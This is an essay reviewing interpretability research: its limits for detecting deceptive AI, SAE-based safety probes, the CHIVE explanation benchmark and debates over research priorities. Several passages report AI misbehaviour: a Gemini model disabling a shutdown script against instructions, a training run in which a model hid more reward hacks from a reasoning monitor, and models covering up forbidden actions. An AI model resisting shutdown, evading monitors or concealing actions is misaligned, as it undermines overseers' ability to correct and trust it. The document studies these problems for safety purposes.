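Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". Interpretability methods make errors, researchers lack known answers to check them against, and it is especially hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. A sufficiently intelligent system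 could also get around behavioural tests. Nanda therefore recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several. But he told 80,000 Hours that if developers get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them.

The events of 2026 fit Nanda's view better. Anthropic has a large interpretability programme and strong reasons to want a reliable scan, yet its risk reports rest mainly on other evidence. The missed incidents also support the words "or otherwise", since Anthropic's audits were mostly behavioural and gave no warning. Nanda's claim is about superintelligent systems, so evidence from today's models can't confirm it. But a method that can't show that current models have no hidden flaws is unlikely to show this for more capable ones, unless the method improves faster than the models do.

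Amodei was describing a hope for future tools, and a year or two of partial results doesn't refute it. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments are also an example of what he had in mind, because work on the model's internals revealed a weakness that a perfect test score had hidden. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the same work as a good example of useful research. Amodei and Nanda therefore agree more about finding problems than about ruling them out.

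Doctors can estimate how often an MRI scan misses a tumour of a given size, because some patients with clear scans later turn out to have one. Developers are only beginning to collect a similar record for AI models. It should include the 2026 incidents and any other flaw found after a clean audit. Even a long record would leave out flaws that are never found, and a model that is good at concealment would have more of those.

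## Do methods validated for one purpose work for another?

Developers have only a short record of the flaws their audits have missed, so they may want to rely on evidence that a method has worked for a different purpose. For example, a probe that has caught harmful requests for months looks like a promising way to catch a deceptive model, and an activation oracle that has helped investigators in auditing games looks like a good way to find out why a model made a mistake.

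### When evidence carries over

Evidence that a method works for one purpose supports using it for another only if both uses involve the same kind of question. A probe for harmful requests is used to classify the text the model is given. Its accuracy at this gives little reason to expect that it can predict whether the model would still refuse a reworded request.

The cases have to be similar too. In the formal version of sufficiency, the score of an explanation *e* is its average error over a distribution of questions, μ. Suppose the new purpose has a different distribution, ν, in which no question is more than *c* times as common as it was in μ. Then

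$$L_\nu(e) \le c\,L_\mu(e)$$

If one kind of conversation made up 1% of the test but makes up all of the new traffic, *c* is 100, and an average test error of 0.1% guarantees only that the new error is at most 10%. If the test included none of the new cases, the test error puts no limit on the new error. The averaging probe for cyberattacks, for example, caught most short attacks but almost no long ones.

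Mistakes should also do about equal harm in both jobs. An auditor who follows a false lead from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) loses some time, but a company that let the NLA block messages would turn away a customer for each false alarm.

When these conditions fail, a method can still work for a new purpose, but its earlier results are weak evidence that it will. Researchers have to test it again.

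### Sparse autoencoders as safeguards

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have put much of their effort into improving two scores, reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction measures how closely the features add up to the original activation, and sparsity measures how few features this takes. Newer SAEs improved on both. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were also good at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, as a safeguard must.

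The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A plain probe weighs every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features might rely only on the concepts that make a request harmful, which should still apply when the prompts change.

To find out, the researchers ran 4,046 prompts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained both kinds of probe on the activations. Some prompts combined a harmful request with a jailbreak. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts.

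The plain probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

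One reason may be that the SAE discarded some information about harmful intent. In another experiment, the team trained plain probes on activations that the SAE had rebuilt and compared them with probes trained on the originals. The probes on rebuilt activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the lost information mattered much more once the prompts changed.

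Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as one tool among others. Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, objected to part of the reasoning, arguing that even a perfect SAE, which split every activation into concepts people understand, might not produce probes that generalise better. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect this. Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

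Marks may well be right that the experiment shows little about how well SAEs describe a model. But a company choosing a monitor doesn't need to settle that, because the plain probe worked better and was cheaper to build.

### Did later results change the picture?

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes sometimes beat plain ones on a particular dataset, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising early results repeatedly "tricked" them. The advantage of SAEs disappeared each time they looked hard for a stronger method to compare with.

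One such advantage came from combining SAE features across many tokens, but it shrank when the researchers compared those features with plain probes that also combined tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore cautions that positive and negative results about SAEs need not contradict each other. The studies differ in which activations they read, how they combine tokens, which classifier they train and what they compare it with.

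Better reconstruction doesn't seem to guarantee better features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known true features. Three of the four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) introduced a design that reconstructs activations more accurately, but probes on its features were about as accurate as probes on the older SAE's features (93.71% versus 93.69%). Its developers included this comparison only to check that they had not made the features worse.

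The weakness may lie in SAEs and not in the general idea of describing activations with a few features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAEs failed to recover the hidden variables in a test with superposition, but sparse coding succeeded. (Sparse coding searches for the best combination of features for each activation, whereas an SAE computes one in a single step.)

SAEs have a better record at revealing things nobody thought to look for. While preparing its data, the DeepMind team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because the harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers removed such differences, which probably improved the plain probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have a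 mixed record because they may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts.

That fits most of the results, but SAEs have alternatives here too. Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws in datasets by reading the passages to which a plain probe gave the highest scores. The DeepMind team thought this method would probably have worked on its own data, but wasn't sure it would have noticed the question marks without an SAE.

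### From audits to explanations: CHIVE

Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs have each helped investigators in some auditing games, though white-box tools had a mixed record on AuditBench. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same three tools help explain odd behaviour that nobody planted.

They judge an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. An explanation here is a claim about behaviour, for example that misleading names in some code caused a model's error. It doesn't have to describe the computation inside the model.

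To collect such behaviour, the researchers built a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It runs the model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. For each edit it collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
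4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers. The table shows some of the agent's other edits.

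| Prompt | Answers that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters named "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters named "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Parameters named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |

The error was more common when the names suggested the two ends of a range. Gemma made it just as often without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script was not the cause. This is good evidence about the cause, and the agent found it without looking inside the model.

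### Three tools, no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a predictor could judge. One claim was that Gemma's rate of misstating the range would change by at least 30 percentage points if the parameters were renamed. The researchers labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they left out anything in between. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, just over half of them true.

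The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. From these alone, it had an AUROC of about 0.81. In other runs, it could also query an activation oracle, or choose tokens and read NLA descriptions or labelled SAE features for them.

None of the tools helped. Across different limits on how much the predictor could use them, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every result was compatible with no effect. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA, which lowered its AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654. The researchers also found no improvement on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when they restored the claims they had filtered out. They had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help either.

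The tools did affect the predictor's answers. NLA descriptions changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the conversation. Adding these hints to the predictor's original estimates changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

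Two cases show how the same tool could help or mislead. In the first, Gemma had wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA descriptions kept returning to that idea and never mentioned the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would say the same about the snippet alone. In the second, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer, but the NLA descriptions were full of famous streamers, and with them it decided that the default setting didn't matter.

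The results probably differ from those in auditing games because the tools were used to answer a different question. A model with a planted flaw often has something in its activations that the prompt doesn't account for. If a model is playing Taboo, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active just before the answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. With randomNum, the cause is in the prompt, along with dozens of other details that might have been responsible. A tool that lists what the model is representing doesn't show which of those details affected the model's behavior.

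### What CHIVE leaves open

The predictor could read the model's internals but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and transplanting activations because these methods come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The finding therefore doesn't apply to those methods, or to circuit analysis. The restriction also means nobody knows the best possible score, since some results may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

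CHIVE also covers only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal. Anyone who can send the model messages can test for these without an interpretability tool, and a full investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees. Auditors need the tools more for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness influenced a decision. Karvonen and colleagues reply that researchers can evaluate a tool only where they know the right answer, and that failure there is a bad sign for harder cases.

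This reply is reasonable but not decisive. When the cause is in the prompt, the conversation alone is strong evidence, and a tool is useful only if it adds to that. If a model had a motive that never showed up in its text, the conversation would reveal less and a tool could add more. The result is therefore strong evidence against using the current tools to explain everyday mistakes. It is weaker evidence about using them on concealed motives, though it does remove one reason for confidence in that use.

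### Suggesting a cause and choosing among causes

People who use these tools often describe them as a way to generate hypotheses that experiments can then test. On this view, CHIVE used the wrong task, because the predictor was given a hypothesis and had to judge whether it was correct. Karvonen and colleagues therefore checked whether anyone had needed an NLA to come up with the best-known discoveries made with one.

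They took four cases from the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Three were the replies in Russian, the incorrect calculator result and the rhyme about the rabbit. In the fourth, Claude kept stating a wrong answer even though its reasoning had reached the right one, and the NLA suggested that Claude had memorised an incorrect label for that problem during training. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models' training data ended before the NLA work came out.

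| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess correct | Opus 4.1: correct within three | Opus 4.5: first guess correct | Opus 4.5: correct within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calculator result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rhyme planning | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

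In every case, the cause the NLA had "discovered" was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The comparison may be slightly biased against the NLA, because whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which could have influenced the details they included. The models' training data may also have included the 2025 study of Haiku, which covered rhyme planning. Four cases, all published successes, are too few for a general rule. But they are among the few public examples of an interpretability tool suggesting why a model behaved strangely, so it matters that a language model could produce the same suggestions from a short description.

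Even when the correct cause can be guessed, the NLA can help with choosing among the guesses. In a list of five plausible causes, four are wrong, and the NLA's descriptions of the Russian case pointed repeatedly to one of the five. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that choosing is usually harder than generating the guesses, because a leading model can probably come up with a roughly correct cause for most behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. However, the predictor was no better at choosing with the tools than without them.

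Generating hypotheses is harder before anyone has noticed odd behaviour. In the game with the hidden reward-model objective, agents had to find the flaw before they could explain it, and those with an NLA succeeded several times as often as those without. Karvonen and colleagues accept that such tools are useful for suggesting what a planted flaw might be, or for finding strange answers among many transcripts. A tool can therefore help researchers find where to look without helping them decide between two explanations, so a test of one ability is poor evidence about the other.

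### From safeguards to science

A safeguard can rely on any information that a probe can read, but a scientist usually wants to know whether the model uses it. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing would.

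A company could use such a probe to catch errors, but a scientist could not conclude from the probe's accuracy that the model based its answer on the right value, because the model gave a different answer on every one of those trials. Barez and colleagues explain that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later parts of the model never use. Low accuracy does not show that the model doesn't use the information either, since the probe may be too limited to read it.

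A probe can also read a direction that influences the model without revealing which parts of that direction matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* found this with a truth probe that read the activations of a model told to give wrong answers. The study ranked SAE features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

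Removing the features that only the probe relied on had the largest effect on the probe's score, so an engineer who judged the intervention by that score would have picked the wrong features. Even the features on both lists did not simply turn honesty on or off. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and the model became no more accurate.

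### From a test to a training signal

Developers may also want to train a model to do better on a test they have used to monitor it. This changes the test's function, because the model now adapts to it. One cautionary example is the written reasoning that developers read to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, terms related to hacking became 61% less common, so anyone monitoring only the wording would have seen a large improvement. But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of hacks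 that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Even a monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have caught only about 89% of all hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end. In a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden from the scorer, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

The run involved text, so it is only an analogy for training a model against a probe. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut. How easily it could remove the information a probe detects may depend on whether it uses that information. If the information is left over from earlier processing, training could remove it without affecting the behaviour. If the model needs it to take the shortcut, hiding it might be harder, though training could still change it into a form the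 probe can't detect.

Training on the results of a test is not always harmful. Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The correct answers came from running the edits on the original model, so a model could not improve its score by leaving something out. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that it would have judged a moral dispute differently if the user had not offered an opinion. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where its judgement did change and 9% of those where it did not, although the researchers had not trained it on questions of this kind.

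A Llama model trained on the same data did equally well on other claims about Qwen's behaviour, so the improvement doesn't show that Qwen had learned to inspect its own activations. The improvement also didn't extend reliably to explanations. When the researchers trained models to write out the causes of their behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger models, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

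### The directions compared

The table covers only the methods and tests described above, so a "no" applies to current tools, not to every possible tool. Two directions have no direct test.

| From | To | Evidence | Does success carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science: SAEs with good reconstruction and sparsity | Safeguards | Plain probes did better on unfamiliar harmful prompts | No |
| Science: the same SAEs | Finding unexpected patterns in data | A question-mark feature exposed a flaw in a dataset | Partly, but simpler methods can find similar flaws |
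| Science: SAEs | Audits | They helped with some planted flaws and hindered agents on others | Sometimes |
| Audits: tools that helped in auditing games | Explaining natural behaviour | No uplift from three read-only tools on CHIVE's 1,294 claims | No, for causes that prompt edits can reveal |
| Safeguards: accurate probes | Science | A probe read the right answer when the model gave a wrong one | Not without an intervention |
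| Monitoring: written reasoning | Training signal | Unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in Google's run | No for text; only an analogy for activations |
| Safeguards: probes for harmful requests | Audits for hidden aims | None | Untested |
| Audits: NLAs and activation oracles | Safeguards on live traffic | None on error rates, though NLAs are too slow to run on every token | Untested |

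## Which purpose should set the standard?

A method that succeeds at one interpretability job often fails at another, so researchers with limited time have to choose which job to work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on specific safety problems instead. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Some researchers think the teams are abandoning the field's most valuable goal, while others think they should have changed course years earlier.

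### The pragmatic argument

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, starts from two commitments. The team's main aim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, should turn out well for humanity. It also wants its research to pay off within about ten years. The rest of the argument has four premises:

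1. Nobody is close to reverse-engineering a large model completely.
2. Partial understanding has already helped with safety.
3. Researchers easily convince themselves that they are making progress when they aren't.
4. Research that gets regular feedback from measurable tasks makes faster progress than research that doesn't.

The team concludes that researchers should pick a safety problem, measure their progress on a proxy task and try the simplest methods first. A proxy task is one that researchers can score today and that stands in for a goal they can't yet measure. For example, nobody can study how future models will behave when they recognise a test, but researchers can take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to suppress its awareness of them, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer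 to the real goal.

The advice about simple methods comes partly from an investigation described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a series of maths problems to solve and received a message that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

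Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally after the same change, so the explanation may hold only for Gemini. The case is good evidence for trying simple methods first, but it isn't evidence that partial knowledge of a model's internals is useful, because nobody needed to look at them.

### How far off is full understanding?

Google DeepMind gives several reasons for its pessimism about complete reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave part of each activation unexplained, and this remainder isn't just noise, because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left out. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Models also now reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations, which are much harder to explain than the choice of a single word. The team suspects that networks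 contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have barely begun to explain.

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, which gives his personal opinion. He points out that in 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in all. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

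The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. He also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and others can devise. He finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, though a sceptic could reasonably take it as a measure of how far the field has to go. Gao next aims to make an interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, from which he hopes researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

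The strongest recent support for the ambitious side comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. The best-known piece of that evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. People who studied the model could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and many of these researchers attributed this to superposition. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. He finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data.

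*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for language models. It finds that most neurons do something a person can describe briefly, and that the descriptions help predict when a neuron will fire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the Goodfire researchers could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

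If this holds up, DeepMind's disappointment had more to do with sparse autoencoders than with networks. But 2.9% may be a larger loss than it sounds, because a model's last improvements take so much training. The discarded activations could also matter most in rare situations, which would hardly show up in an average over ordinary text. The blogger testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership.

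### Is the mechanism the wrong thing to study?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott made a more basic criticism in their May 2025 article for AI Frontiers. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that researchers shouldn't start with its smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without tracking every molecule in the atmosphere.

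Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected a model's output, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared in a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on a single task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, but the parts of the model it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

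Their most important objection for safety is that a model is large partly because it has to handle many cases that no simple rule covers. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out some of these cases, and risks often arise in unusual ones. This counts against DeepMind's partial understanding as much as against Gao's programme. DeepMind accepts that its understanding will be incomplete and hopes to ignore the messy part of the network or limit its effects. That may be good enough for a safeguard with several layers of protection, but an auditor still could not say what the messy part might do.

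AI Frontiers instead recommends representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. However, it too can miss exceptions, because it summarises a complicated network in a few directions. It is also close to the pragmatists' approach. The most successful vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 work, published later that year, came from contrasting prompts rather than from a catalogue of the model's parts. Hendrycks and DeepMind now recommend much of the same research, and disagree mainly about whether the field should have foreseen this shift.

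In August 2025, Potts answered sceptics who say that interpretability never improves anything. He replied that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival type of language model. He conceded much more on safety, writing that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used the model's circuits or activations to find the cause.

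He also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to break down. Soon afterwards, Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on a test it had recognised, which was an early case of the breakdown he expected.

### Can proxy tasks keep research honest?

DeepMind's belief that researchers fool themselves comes from experience. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and measured its progress by how closely they reconstructed activations. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say how much reducing the error helped, or how small the error had to be. The team says it learned far more once it used SAEs for a specific task, such as detecting harmful requests.

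The main objection is that important science rarely begins with a use in mind. In a comment on DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thinks this kind of reasoning steers people away from major discoveries.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes the same point with the history of glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, an extremely useful product. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope that magnified about twenty times. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau believes AI offers a similar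 opportunity, because researchers can take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

A reader of Bau's essay objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to settle a long-running dispute about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo therefore had a question and an observation that could help answer it, which is close to what DeepMind asks of exploratory work. He also depended on lenses that craftsmen had perfected for a practical purpose.

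*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves room for curiosity by advising researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether their insight is real. The team admits that this might sacrifice some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because it is enjoyable. Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with reaching many of these conclusions first, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Shah and Ngo could both be right, since rare discoveries might matter more than many small improvements, but neither has figures that would settle the question.

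A proxy can also diverge from the goal it stands for. DeepMind acknowledges this, giving the example of a lie detector that responds only to written plans to lie. The team recommends looking regularly for ways this could happen and replacing the proxy when it does.

Researchers also disagree about which proxies drift least. One commenter on the post prefers artificial models built to resemble future ones. For example, prefilling often gets current models to reveal secrets, but a more capable model might recognise it, and researchers could build a model that does so now. DeepMind usually prefers real models, because constructed ones may have quirks that don't generalise. In the auditing games, a tool's success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the flaw, which supports DeepMind's caution.

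Revising a proxy works only if someone can tell it has drifted. Researchers looking for hidden aims have few confirmed cases to check against, so a proxy could mislead them for years. This is a serious weakness, because hidden aims are among the dangers that researchers in the pragmatic programme most want to address.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that a field that keeps whatever beats the baselines will end up with methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. He advises the field to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone can test by experiment.

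The answer works for some tasks. A safeguard may get better at catching harmful requests without any new understanding, and that needn't matter to the company running it. Predicting the effect of an intervention is a better test of understanding, provided that researchers also measure how well people or models can predict it without the explanation. Without that comparison, the tools in the CHIVE experiments might have seemed to provide understanding.

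### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how these work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main subjects are monitoring misalignment that a model never expresses in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

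Lindsey's reasons include the following:

- Safety staff already need interpretability. They want to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models.
- Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
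- Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators have to find out why and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation influenced it.

The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how the effects of training generalise. It also wants to describe models at several levels of abstraction, no longer only in terms of their smallest parts. In its work on methods, it recently improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. The original version measures how small changes to activations affect the model at many positions in a text, then averages the results. Some positions are very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor results.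 In their tests, the new version better revealed the intermediate steps a model uses to reach an answer.

Anthropic's new aims are close to DeepMind's, but the two teams work differently. According to DeepMind's 2025 account, Lindsey likes to explore a strange behaviour with every available tool until the cause becomes clear. He finds measurable tasks useful for checking the final result but not especially helpful before then. DeepMind considers his team unusually successful at this but advises most other researchers to set tighter limits on their exploration.

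Lindsey's second reason also complicates DeepMind's advice. Researchers solved the Gemini shutdown puzzle with a simple method, reading the model's written reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, that method will work less often, and researchers will need to look inside models sooner. This strengthens the case for studying internals, though it doesn't show that researchers need a complete account of them.

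Needing to find root causes also doesn't show that current tools can find them. The tools didn't help in CHIVE, and in the Mythos 5 investigation they added less than the black-box restarts did. Anthropic has good reasons to choose this problem, but it hasn't yet shown that interpretability is the best way to solve it.

### Judging research by the decisions it changes

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) suggests a standard that could apply across the field. Research is actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide someone's actions towards a goal outside interpretability. The paper defines an action as a decision that a person would not otherwise have made, such as removing faulty training data or overriding a medical diagnosis.

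They rate research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action works. Many papers do poorly on the first scale. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

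For research that aims to change what a model does, they propose four tests:

- **Usefulness compared with ordinary methods.** Steering should do better than a well-written prompt or a little extra training, and not just better than other forms of steering.
- **Faithfulness.** Changing the parts that an explanation identifies should have the predicted effect.
- **Generalisation.** The finding should hold for other inputs, training runs and models.
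- **Specificity.** An intervention on a model's tone should leave its facts and other abilities alone.

Explanations for users must meet different standards. A doctor should be able to understand an explanation, make better decisions with it, and get a similar one when the input barely changes. A faithful explanation can still fail if clinicians can't follow it. For regulators, Orgad and colleagues ask whether a method makes new kinds of oversight possible, such as verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanism. They describe that problem as largely unsolved.

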